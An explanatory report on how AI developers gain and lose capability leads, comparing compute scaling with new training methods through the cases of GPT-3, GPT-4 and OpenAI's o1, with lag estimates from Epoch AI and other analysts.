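# New methods and larger training runs as sources of AI capability leads

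## What counts as a capability lead, and how its two sources are told apart

An AI developer has a capability lead when no rival can yet match its model on a stated measure. The two main ways to get a lead are to train with more computation than anyone else and to find a training method that rivals do not have. Developers often combine both in the same model, so it takes care to determine which one produced a lead, and more care to determine when the lead ended.

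### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set these numbers in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions on an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

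The later stages are called post-training. Developers show the base model worked examples of the behaviour they want and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human ratings, or from an automatic check where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and code. Automatic checks are very important for reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. After post-training, the company releases the model in a product or keeps it for its own staff.

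Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into all this, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Pretraining takes most of it in many models; the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described it as often the most computationally intensive stage. For that stage there is a handy approximation, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

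Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which relays the experts' figure. That is about 170 times as much as the 70-billion-parameter model needs.

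More compute gives better models because a network with more parameters can hold more patterns and more text gives it more patterns to find. Researchers have measured the improvement and found scaling laws, in which the error in a model's predictions falls smoothly as compute rises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, illustrates the idea in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* with hypothetical round numbers: a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. This smooth improvement applies to narrow measures such as prediction error. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses "performance" for those measures and "capabilities" for what a model can do in the world, because a capability may appear abruptly while performance improves gradually.

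### Moving along the curve, shifting it, or starting a new one

A scaling advance is a gain from using more training compute with a method rivals already know. Everybody can see how capability increases with compute under that method.

An efficiency gain reaches the same capability with less compute, without opening a new way of using compute. Amodei calls this shifting the curve. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds such gains, frequently of about 1.2 times, sometimes of 2 and once in a while of 10. These gains are usually measured as compute-equivalent gains. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) assigns a gain of 2 to an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given result. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the method, so by this measure twice the chips and a twofold efficiency gain are equivalent.

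A paradigm innovation is a new method that gives developers another way to turn compute into capability. Amodei's example is reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes out. Until 2023 developers had mainly scaled pretraining, and from 2024 they could scale this kind of reinforcement learning as well.

We can find out which of these lies behind a lead by asking whether a hypothetical rival would match the leader's model if it had the same compute but not the method, and whether it would if it had the method but not the compute. Pilz and colleagues write performance as $p = f(b)$, where $b$ is the compute budget and $f$ is the efficiency of the method. With $L$ for the leader and $R$ for the rival, the test compares first $f_R(b_L)$ and then $f_L(b_R)$ with the leader's actual result, $f_L(b_L)$.

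A lead is a scaling advance if a rival with only the leader's compute would match the leader and a rival with only its method would not. If the reverse is true, the lead comes from the method. Often neither rival would match the leader, because a developer that trains a bigger model usually improves its methods in the same run. In that case, the best one can do is divide the lead between the two sources. For example, a leader with four times the compute and a twofold efficiency gain has eight times the effective compute. That is three doublings, two of which come from compute, so compute accounts for two thirds of the advantage when measured in doublings.

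The test counts both efficiency gains and paradigm innovations as method. They differ in whether a rival without the method could make up for it by spending more on the old approach, but this distinction isn't sharp. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times the pretraining compute, though it made models much more expensive to run. So extra compute can substitute even for a new paradigm, at least over some range. Whether a rival can catch up this way depends on how much compute it needs, since a rich company can buy twice as much but usually not 30 times as much.

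The rate also changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest target for prediction error and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. The experiments were small, with models of at most 29 million parameters, but they are enough to show that a method's compute savings can be stated only for a given scale and relative to a given alternative.

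The source of a lead can also change over time. Amodei observed in January 2025 that every developer was still spending so little on the reinforcement-learning stage that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. A rival with the method and a strong pretrained model could therefore follow cheaply. He expected that to end soon, as all developers scaled up this stage. If he was right, the lead from a new paradigm comes from the method alone at first, then gradually comes to depend on scale.

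### Two hard examples

In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that most of any increase go into parameters. Their exponents were 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for text, so a tenfold budget meant a model 5.4 times larger and 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold budget. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which used the same compute as the earlier model Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tasks.

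Is that a scaling advance, since it is a rule about scaling? No. Gopher is very nearly the imaginary rival of the first question, with the same compute and without the method, and it lost. The second question gets a "no" as well: a developer with the rule and a tenth of the budget would have trained a better small model than before, but not a Chinchilla. What the rule gives is an efficiency gain. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 3.7 times for the training budgets they take as typical of 2023, which would let a developer reach an old-recipe model's results with roughly a quarter of the compute. They also calculate that the gain is close to nothing at the small scales where Kaplan and colleagues worked and grows from there, so the developers with the most compute had the most to gain from a rule that anyone could read. (The calculation assumes that developers really had been following the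 older recipe, which for many models nobody outside knows.)

The rule minimises prediction error for a given training budget and does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Many developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than the rule prescribes, because small models are cheaper to run. So a departure from Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is not evidence that a developer has failed to copy the method.

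Mixture-of-experts models are also hard to classify, because their parameter count can grow without a matching growth in compute. Each model contains many sub-networks, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. A model with trillions of parameters may therefore look like a scaling advance without being one, so $N$ in the formula above has to be the number of parameters that each token actually uses. The method itself is a clear efficiency gain. Gundlach and colleagues, drawing on other people's experiments, take the gain to be about 2 at every scale, which means a developer without the method needs about twice the compute to match a rival that has it.

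But "the method" can mean both an idea and the engineering needed to benefit from it, and a rival may have only the idea. Mixture of experts was public knowledge well before DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024, but Amodei credits DeepSeek with innovations that pushed it further than before.

### Putting models on one scale

Judging whether a rival has matched a model requires a measure of capability. Single benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, work poorly over long periods because models reach the top scores within years or even months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined many benchmarks, and the research organisation Epoch AI maintains the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

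The technique comes from educational testing, where students sit different exams and examiners still want to compare them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score to expect from model $m$ on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that governs how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits all three sets of numbers at once to the scores it has collected, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so the index does not assume that compute makes models better. That assumption would make the index a poor tool for finding out how much of a lead came from compute.

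Ho and colleagues acknowledge that giving each model a single number is a simplification. Some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than the fit predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so the average can hide a real lead in coding. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that a model's score may change as new results come in, and that developers who optimise for benchmarks can get scores that overstate their models' capabilities.

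### Lags and gaps

The lag is the time between when a model first reaches a level of capability and when a rival's model first matches it. OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. If R1 counts as matching o1-preview, the lag is 130 days, or 4.3 months.

The same interval can measure two different gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. On 20 January 2025, with o1-preview as the measure, it was 4.3 months. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. On 12 September 2024 that was also 4.3 months, though nobody could have known it then. The two dates don't give a forward-looking gap for January 2025, because OpenAI had moved on from o1-preview by then.

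The two gaps differ when the follower moves more slowly than the leader. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated both for Kimi K3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced K3 on 16 July 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Its provisional ECI score of 155.5 fell between those of two OpenAI models, which put the backward-looking gap at 4.4 months counting from the higher-scoring model and 5.3 months counting from the lower-scoring one. Trend lines through both countries' best models gave 6.1 months.

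scaling01 forecast that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch and just under 8 months after K3's announcement. The forecast relies on a converted score for Mythos Preview. The backward-looking figure is also less certain than it looks. The 90% interval around K3's score spans 4.3 points, and scaling01 estimates that OpenAI gains about 14 points a year, so the interval is equivalent to about three and a half months of progress.

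If nobody has closed a lead yet, its lag is known only to be at least the time elapsed so far. An average of completed lags leaves out these open leads, which may well turn out to be the longest.

A lead can also continue after a lag ends. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of an efficiency gain that everyone shares. It lowers the cost of reaching a given level of capability, so more developers can reach it (the access effect), and it raises the level each developer can reach with its existing budget (the performance effect). When the follower reaches the leader's earlier level, the leader has already used its larger budget to move beyond it.

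### What counts as catching up

Copying a method and matching a capability can each happen without the other. A rival may work out how to train a reasoning model and still get a worse one because its pretrained model is weaker. It may also match the results without the method, for example through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Strictly, distillation uses the other model's full output probabilities, but outsiders mostly have access only to its text. The 2026 safety report mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Because distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, it can shorten a lag but cannot by itself produce a new lead.

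The choice of test matters as much. Moonshot AI's K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for K3. But in Epoch AI's preliminary results on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2-Pro, a model seven months older.

Then there is the question of when a model begins to exist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 and DeepSeek-V3 in December, about six months apart. Amodei counts from training instead, and describes V3 as close to US models 7 to 10 months older. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and outsiders cannot check his training dates, but the point is sound. If each company holds a finished model for some time before release, then

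$$\text{lag by release} = \text{lag by existence} + (\text{rival's delay} - \text{leader's delay})$$

Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. If a rival released its models the day they were ready, comparing release dates would understate Anthropic's lead over it by those six weeks. Lags are still usually measured by release dates because these are public, while other dates, such as when staff first got access, mostly are not.

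### The parts of a lag

Between the leader's model and the rival's, several things have to happen:

- The rival learns that the thing is possible. A public demonstration settles this in a day. A model that stays inside the company may not settle it at all.
- It works out the method. For Chinchilla this meant reading a paper; nobody had to train the 400 models again. A secret method may take real research.
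- It obtains the compute. This can mean money, chips and a building to put them in, or nothing, if the rival already has enough.
- It trains the model. Pretraining takes weeks or months, and a rival that already has a strong base model can skip it and run only the later stages.
- It releases the model, after whatever testing and hesitation that involves.

A scaling advance should delay rivals mainly while they obtain compute and train, and a new method while they learn of it and work it out. These stages overlap, so the lag is not simply the sum of their lengths. A company may order chips long before it knows what it will train on them. It may also have already been working on the same idea, in which case it needs almost no time to learn of the method and work it out, and a short lag is not evidence of copying.

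## GPT-3 and GPT-4: leads from larger training runs

OpenAI gained its first two big leads in language models mostly by training larger models than anyone else. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Rivals passed both models years ago, and the leads are convenient to study because they have ended.

### What was new in GPT-3

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. That was ten times as many as any earlier dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token. They kept the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, except that some of the attention layers, which relate each token to the ones before it, now used mainly nearby tokens. They described the rest as "relatively straightforward scaling up". They trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens,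 so the formula $C \approx 6ND$ gives about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP of training compute.

To measure the effect of size, OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens. Prediction error kept falling along the known scaling law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure at the end. The larger models were also better at picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. Given such examples, GPT-3 scored 86.4% on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage. The previous best was 68.0%. The large increase in size did not bring the diminishing returns that, according to the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, many people had expected.

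OpenAI published many details of how it trained GPT-3. Brown and colleagues listed the number of layers, the batch sizes, the learning rates and the mix of training data (60% filtered web pages, 22% pages that people had linked to, the rest books and Wikipedia). The scaling laws behind the project had been public since January 2020. OpenAI withheld the weights, so outsiders could use GPT-3 only through a paid interface. It also withheld the software that spread the training over many chips, so rivals had to work out for themselves how to run the training.

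### Who matched GPT-3, and when

Ben Cottier, then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, traced how models like GPT-3 spread up to September 2022. He counted a model as GPT-3-like if it was dense, predicted text, used at least $10^{23}$ FLOP and was trained on enough data for the scaling laws to apply. Thirteen models qualified, including GPT-3. Because this definition doesn't measure capability, he compared the models' results separately where developers had published them. The table lists his main cases, with months counted from the GPT-3 paper.

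| Model | Developer | Date | Months | Against GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | finished training December 2020 | 7 | better |
| HyperClova | Naver, South Korea | announced May 2021 | 12 | even odds that it was at least as good |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | announced December 2021 | 19 | probably similar, in Chinese |
| PaLM | Google | published April 2022 | 18 to the finished model | clearly better |
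| OPT-175B | Meta | published May 2022 | 23 | about 2% worse on 14 benchmarks |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, China | announced August 2022 | 26 | probably better |

The lag between GPT-3 and Gopher depends on which dates are compared. The seven-month figure runs from the publication of GPT-3 to DeepMind's completion of Gopher, a better model. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI had finished GPT-3 seven months before publishing the paper, which would make the lag between finished models about 14 months. DeepMind waited a full year to publish Gopher, so the lag between papers was 19 months.

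OPT-175B was the only successful attempt to copy GPT-3 deliberately rather than build a different model at the same scale. Cottier counted a replication as successful if its results on shared benchmarks differed from GPT-3's by no more than 2%, and OPT only just met that threshold. He has since written that he would probably no longer count it, because it was weaker in practice. If OPT doesn't count, 23 months is too short for this measure, and the next candidate whose weights researchers could request is GLM-130B, at 26 months.

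### What held the rivals back

Replicating GPT-3 required no new algorithmic ideas once its paper was out, and the largest obstacle Cottier found was compute. He estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million (90% interval: $5 million to $33 million) and that compute for the whole project, including failed runs and preliminary experiments, cost about $49 million. Across projects of this kind, compute made up about 87% of combined spending on compute and salaries.

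Two of the failures make the point better than the successes. PanGu-alpha, a Chinese model, had 207 billion parameters but used only about $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and Cottier is 90% confident that it fell clearly short of GPT-3. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, set out to replicate GPT-3 and ended up in February 2022 with GPT-NeoX-20B, which was about a ninth of the size and also clearly worse. Its lead engineer thought the team had a 40–50% chance of having had the skill to do the full job and simply never got the chips. (Cottier suspects that this is optimistic, since a team that never tries at full scale never meets the problems that come with it.)

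Engineering talent was the second requirement. Training a model of this size means splitting it across hundreds of chips and keeping them all busy for weeks, which few people had done. Apart from BLOOM, which a large open collaboration built, only organisations with teams of ten or more produced a GPT-3-like model.

Other companies then made this knowledge easier to get. In 2019, the chip maker NVIDIA released Megatron-LM, a code library for splitting large models across chips. In April 2021, its researchers explained how to extend the approach to thousands of chips. This work filled the gap OpenAI had left by keeping its own software private. Meta used Megatron-LM for OPT-175B. The Israeli start-up AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and the BLOOM project also used it. Each team no longer had to write the hardest part of the code, though it still needed almost as much compute.

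Sponsors provided computing power to some groups that could not pay for it. The cloud company CoreWeave let EleutherAI use its chips for free, partly to test its new hardware, and French research agencies gave BLOOM about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. This support brought small groups roughly to the level the leading companies had reached in 2020, but by then those companies had moved further ahead.

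Training a model like GPT-3 also became cheaper while rivals waited. Meta's final run for OPT cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of what OpenAI's run for GPT-3 cost. Most of the difference came from a newer chip, NVIDIA's A100, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, compared with 125 trillion for its predecessor. Meta also seems to have used its chips more fully, running them at 47% of their peak speed, compared with 21% for OpenAI. From March 2022, developers could also use the Chinchilla rule. Cottier calculated that following it would have matched GPT-3's prediction error with a model of 15 billion parameters and a third of the compute.

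None of this explains why Google took about 18 months to finish PaLM, since it had the chips, the money and the engineers. A former Google engineer told Cottier that the company clearly had the resources to build an equivalent even before OpenAI did, but that it might not have been a priority. DeepMind was already scaling up its language models when GPT-3 came out, and Gopher followed within months. Cottier's best guess is that the news of GPT-3 brought forward the work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a wide 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

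The OPT paper appeared 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta's project took 78 days to produce the finished model, including 33 days of training, and about four more months passed before publication. That leaves more than 16 months before the project began. Meta could have started earlier if it had wanted to, though it would have paid more and lacked some of the tools, so most of its lag was not spent on training or working out the method.

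### GPT-4 and what OpenAI kept secret

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits almost everything the GPT-3 paper had disclosed. The company confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer that it had trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human ratings. Beyond that, it gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing competition and safety.

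Outsiders have had to estimate GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI estimates $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, based on the number of chips and the length of the run, and labels the estimate low-precision. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, this is about 67 times the compute of GPT-3, and GPT-4 was the first model at this scale.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects from law to physics, when it saw five worked examples first. The best outside language model under the same conditions, a version of Google's PaLM, got 70.7%. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-3.5, got 70.0%, so OpenAI had been about level with Google on this test until GPT-4.

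### When rivals matched GPT-4

MMLU is the most convenient measure of a match, because Google, Anthropic and Meta all reported it for their models. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The table gives the rivals' own scores and, for the first Chinese model, the 14 months that Epoch AI finds on its Capabilities Index. The last column counts from the end of GPT-4's training, which was in August 2022, 218 days before the release according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

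| First match | Date | Measure | Rival and GPT-4 | Months from release | Months from end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 1.0 Ultra | announced 6 December 2023 | MMLU, with 32 sampled lines of reasoning per question | 90.0% and 87.3% | 8.8 | 16.0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | MMLU, five examples | 86.8% and 86.4% | 11.7 | 18.9 |
| First Chinese model | about May 2024 | Epoch Capabilities Index | at least equal | 14 | about 21 |
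| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | MMLU, five examples | 87.3% and 86.4% | 16.3 | 23.5 |

Google's date is the most doubtful. Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 when both models could sample many lines of reasoning for each question and use them to settle on an answer. On the five-example version, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. Google also announced the model in December 2023 but didn't release it to the public until February 2024. By a stricter standard, Google could be said not to have matched GPT-4 by December, which would make Anthropic the first to do so, after almost a year.

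Anthropic's margin of 0.4 points is also better described as a match than a lead. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance alone moves a score by about 0.3 points. Meta's match depends on the choice of tests. On their own set of four benchmarks, Cloutier and colleagues credit Llama 3.1 405B only with overtaking GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Release dates understate OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI had a finished model for seven months before outsiders could compare their own models with it. Later tuning probably didn't make GPT-4 much better on these tests during that time. OpenAI reports that the base model and the fine-tuned one did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, and the published 86.4% is the base model's score. This capability therefore very likely existed in August 2022.

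The lags in the last column are upper limits, because the rivals also waited to release finished models. If Anthropic held Claude 3 Opus for two months before release, its lag was about 17 months instead of 19.

Cloutier and colleagues point out that between GPT-4's release and the middle of 2024, OpenAI worked more on making the model cheaper and faster than on making it more capable. This made it easier for rivals to catch up, because one that reached GPT-4's level in the spring of 2024 had also nearly matched OpenAI's best public model.

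### How the compute barrier fell

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least $10^{25}$ FLOP of compute, and another 22 that might have used that much. The 33 came from 12 developers, including three Chinese companies (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI), the French start-up Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

The threshold is roughly half of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Fifteen other models, from OpenAI and seven rivals, have estimates at or above GPT-4's $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Epoch AI gives no estimate for several more models, such as OpenAI's reasoning models, but includes them because of their performance and their developers' resources.

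Training at GPT-3's scale had spread similarly. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counts five models above $10^{23}$ FLOP by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024. Both times, a scale that only a handful of developers had reached became fairly common in two to three years, although GPT-4 used 67 times as much compute as GPT-3.

Part of the reason is that the largest runs kept growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a growth rate of 4.6 times a year. At that rate, a run of GPT-4's size is about a fifth of the largest run after one year and a twentieth after two. A company that builds enough computing capacity for the next largest run can therefore match the previous one at little extra cost. The first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than $10^{26}$ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, with 22 times the compute of GPT-4.

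A large training run did not by itself give a Chinese lab a model as capable as GPT-4. Zhipu AI released GLM-4 in January 2024, ten months after GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates its training compute with high precision at $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, a little over half of GPT-4's. The first Chinese model to match GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index came 14 months after GPT-4. GLM-4 may have had too little compute, or Zhipu's methods may still have been behind, and the dates are not enough to determine which.

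### Chips or recipe?

Developers probably spent part of the wait for a GPT-4 rival raising money and building clusters. An A100 working at 40% of its peak speed does about $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. A thousand of them would take about a month to complete a training run of GPT-3's size and more than five years to complete one of GPT-4's size. Finishing the larger run in 100 days would take nearly 20,000 chips. Newer chips reduced that number, but in 2022 a company that could comfortably train GPT-3 was still far from being able to train GPT-4.

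Google designs its own AI chips and didn't need to raise outside money. In May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, it said Gemini was already in training, so it had begun before it could have learned much from the released model. It must have spent most of the 8.8 months it lagged behind GPT-4 on training, tuning and testing, and little on raising money or copying OpenAI.

Anthropic was a young company that had to raise money for chips from investors and cloud providers. It needed less time to work out the training recipe because former OpenAI staff had founded it. Capital and chips were therefore the more likely bottleneck, though its release dates don't prove this.

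Meta could afford a cluster whenever it wanted one. Llama 3.1 405B used $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about 120 times the compute of GPT-3, so Meta needed much more hardware than it had used for OPT two years earlier. But much of its 16-month lag behind GPT-4 may again have been due to its priorities.

The public record is not enough to date either part for the Chinese developers. GLM-4 does put an upper limit on one of them, because Zhipu had access to a cluster for a training run of more than $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2023. If Zhipu could also have done a slightly larger run, that leaves about four of the 14 months for everything else.

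In all four cases, the training recipe seems to have been the smaller part of catching up. OpenAI had kept its recipe secret, but the rivals still caught up, and the timing fits their access to chips and their reasons to hurry better than it fits any visible breakthrough. This is an inference from dates, though, and a developer that spent six months quietly fixing its training data would look the same from outside.

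### How much of the lead was size?

GPT-3 easily meets the test for a scaling advance. DeepMind used the published method with nearly twice the compute, and its model Gopher outperformed GPT-3. EleutherAI also had the method but less compute, and its model performed worse than GPT-3. Besides compute, OpenAI had the engineering to use it and was willing to spend the money before anyone had proved that it would pay off. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 came about 11 months earlier than the trend in training compute and experts' expectations would have suggested.

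GPT-4 is harder. OpenAI's own experiments cover half of the test. Before the run had got far, its researchers fitted a curve to the prediction error of much smaller models that they had trained with the same methods:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $L$ is the error, $C$ the compute and $c$ the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI reports that the curve, fitted to models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. A similar curve, fitted to models with at most a thousandth of the compute, predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming problems. A rival using OpenAI's methods with less compute would therefore have had a higher error, so matching GPT-4 with those methods required a training run of similar size.

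The curve does not show whether a rival with 20,000 chips and its own methods would have got the same result, because OpenAI's curve might have been better than everyone else's at every budget.

GPT-4's advantage over PaLM can be roughly split between compute and method if we assume that OpenAI followed the Chinchilla rule, which recommends training on 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind had published the rule in March 2022, five months before GPT-4 was finished. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, or fewer than 1.5 per parameter, using about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. GPT-4 used about eight times as much compute, which is three doublings. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that following the rule gives a gain of 3.7 times for such compute budgets, equivalent to nearly two more doublings. Compute would then account for about three fifths of GPT-4's advantage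 and the published rule for the other two fifths, before counting anything OpenAI kept to itself. But OpenAI has never said how it divided its compute between parameters and tokens, and this estimate is wrong if it didn't follow the rule.

Later models give indirect evidence that GPT-4's lead came from more than a larger training run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 1.8 times GPT-4's compute, nearly two years after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, but the model scored only 0.9 points higher on MMLU. Methods generally improve over two years, so one would expect Meta to have needed less compute than OpenAI for a similar score. One possible explanation is network design. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, while persistent reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed, describe GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model. If that design made training about twice as compute-efficient, it would account for the whole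 difference in compute. Another possible explanation is that MMLU is a poor measure of capability near the top of its range, where some of the remaining questions have wrong answer keys and extra capability hardly raises the score.

Epoch AI's compute estimates for Gemini Ultra and Claude 3 Opus can't be used to test the relation between compute and performance, because the method used to make them assumes such a relation. It infers compute from benchmark results, which were part of the basis for the Gemini estimate and almost the entire basis for the Claude one. Gemini Ultra is therefore not a reliable similar example, even though it has an estimated $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and scored lower than GPT-4 on the five-example test. When Epoch AI tried the method on models whose compute it knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

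Inflection AI, an American start-up, reported in March 2024 that its Inflection-2.5 model performed nearly as well as GPT-4 and had been trained with 40% as much compute. If so, better methods had made up for most of the missing compute within a year of GPT-4's release. However, these were Inflection's own results, and Epoch AI thinks the model probably used somewhat more than 40% of GPT-4's compute.

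The training data may have mattered as much as the model's design, and it is the part outsiders know least about. OpenAI mixed some of the practice problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, into GPT-4's pretraining text. GPT-4's score of 92.0% on that test, against 58.8% for the best outside language model, therefore reflects practice on similar problems as well as the model's size. OpenAI disclosed this addition and checked its other tests for overlap with the training data, but it did not disclose what else it had chosen to include or leave out.

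## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1: a lead from a new training method

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, and published test scores for a stronger version, o1, that was not yet ready for customers. Most rivals had needed more chips to catch up with GPT-3 and GPT-4. By late 2024 several had already trained models at GPT-4's scale, but they lacked a way to train those models to reason.

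### What OpenAI disclosed and what it hid

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve o1's chain of thought. During training, the model got better at correcting its mistakes, breaking hard steps into easier ones and changing its approach when the first one failed.

The most useful part for rivals was probably a pair of graphs. One shows o1's accuracy on mathematics problems rising smoothly as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and the other shows it rising as the model used more compute to think about each problem. Both put compute on a logarithmic scale, as graphs of scaling laws do. Although OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, anyone could now see that both uses of compute were worth scaling.

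The mathematics problems came from the AIME, a contest for the strongest American high-school students. With one attempt at each 2024 problem, OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o got 9.3% right, o1-preview 44.6% and o1 74.4%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, the three models scored 50.6%, 73.3% and 77.3%. The lead covered fewer kinds of task than GPT-4's had. On MMLU, the 57-subject test, o1 beat GPT-4o by less than three points, and human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks.

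OpenAI did not publish o1's learning algorithm, the way it rewarded answers, the training problems, the size of the model or the amount of compute. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them only a model-written summary. OpenAI said it hid them because it wanted to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning for signs of manipulation, and because it did not want to show users reasoning that it had not trained to follow its policies. It also cited competitive advantage.

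OpenAI's announcement did reveal some details of o1. It included several chains of thought as examples, and its description of the method ruled out some possibilities. *o1 a technical primer* relays an argument that readers could reconstruct quite a lot from the announcement alone. In the primer's interpretation, o1 explores and backtracks within one long piece of text, because reinforcement learning has made it good at that, rather than running a separate search program over possible solutions.

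### Ideas that were public before o1

*O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the published work that a team starting from the announcement could use. In 2022 Google researchers showed that language models do better at arithmetic and similar tasks when the prompt leads them through intermediate steps. The same year, Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, a method in which a model writes out its reasoning for many problems and is then trained on the attempts that reached the right answer. In August 2024, a month before o1, Snell and colleagues found that using more compute on each answer could help more than using a larger model.

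OpenAI had published its own precursor to o1. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (May 2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people label about 800,000 steps in mathematical solutions, then trained a second model to judge steps in the same way. When they used this model to choose among many attempts at a problem, it picked correct solutions more often than a model trained only on final answers. Lightman later worked on o1, as he and two colleagues discuss in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. But the 2023 paper did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so anyone who took it as a guide was missing an important part of the method and had a strong hint that step-by-step rewards were the key to o1.

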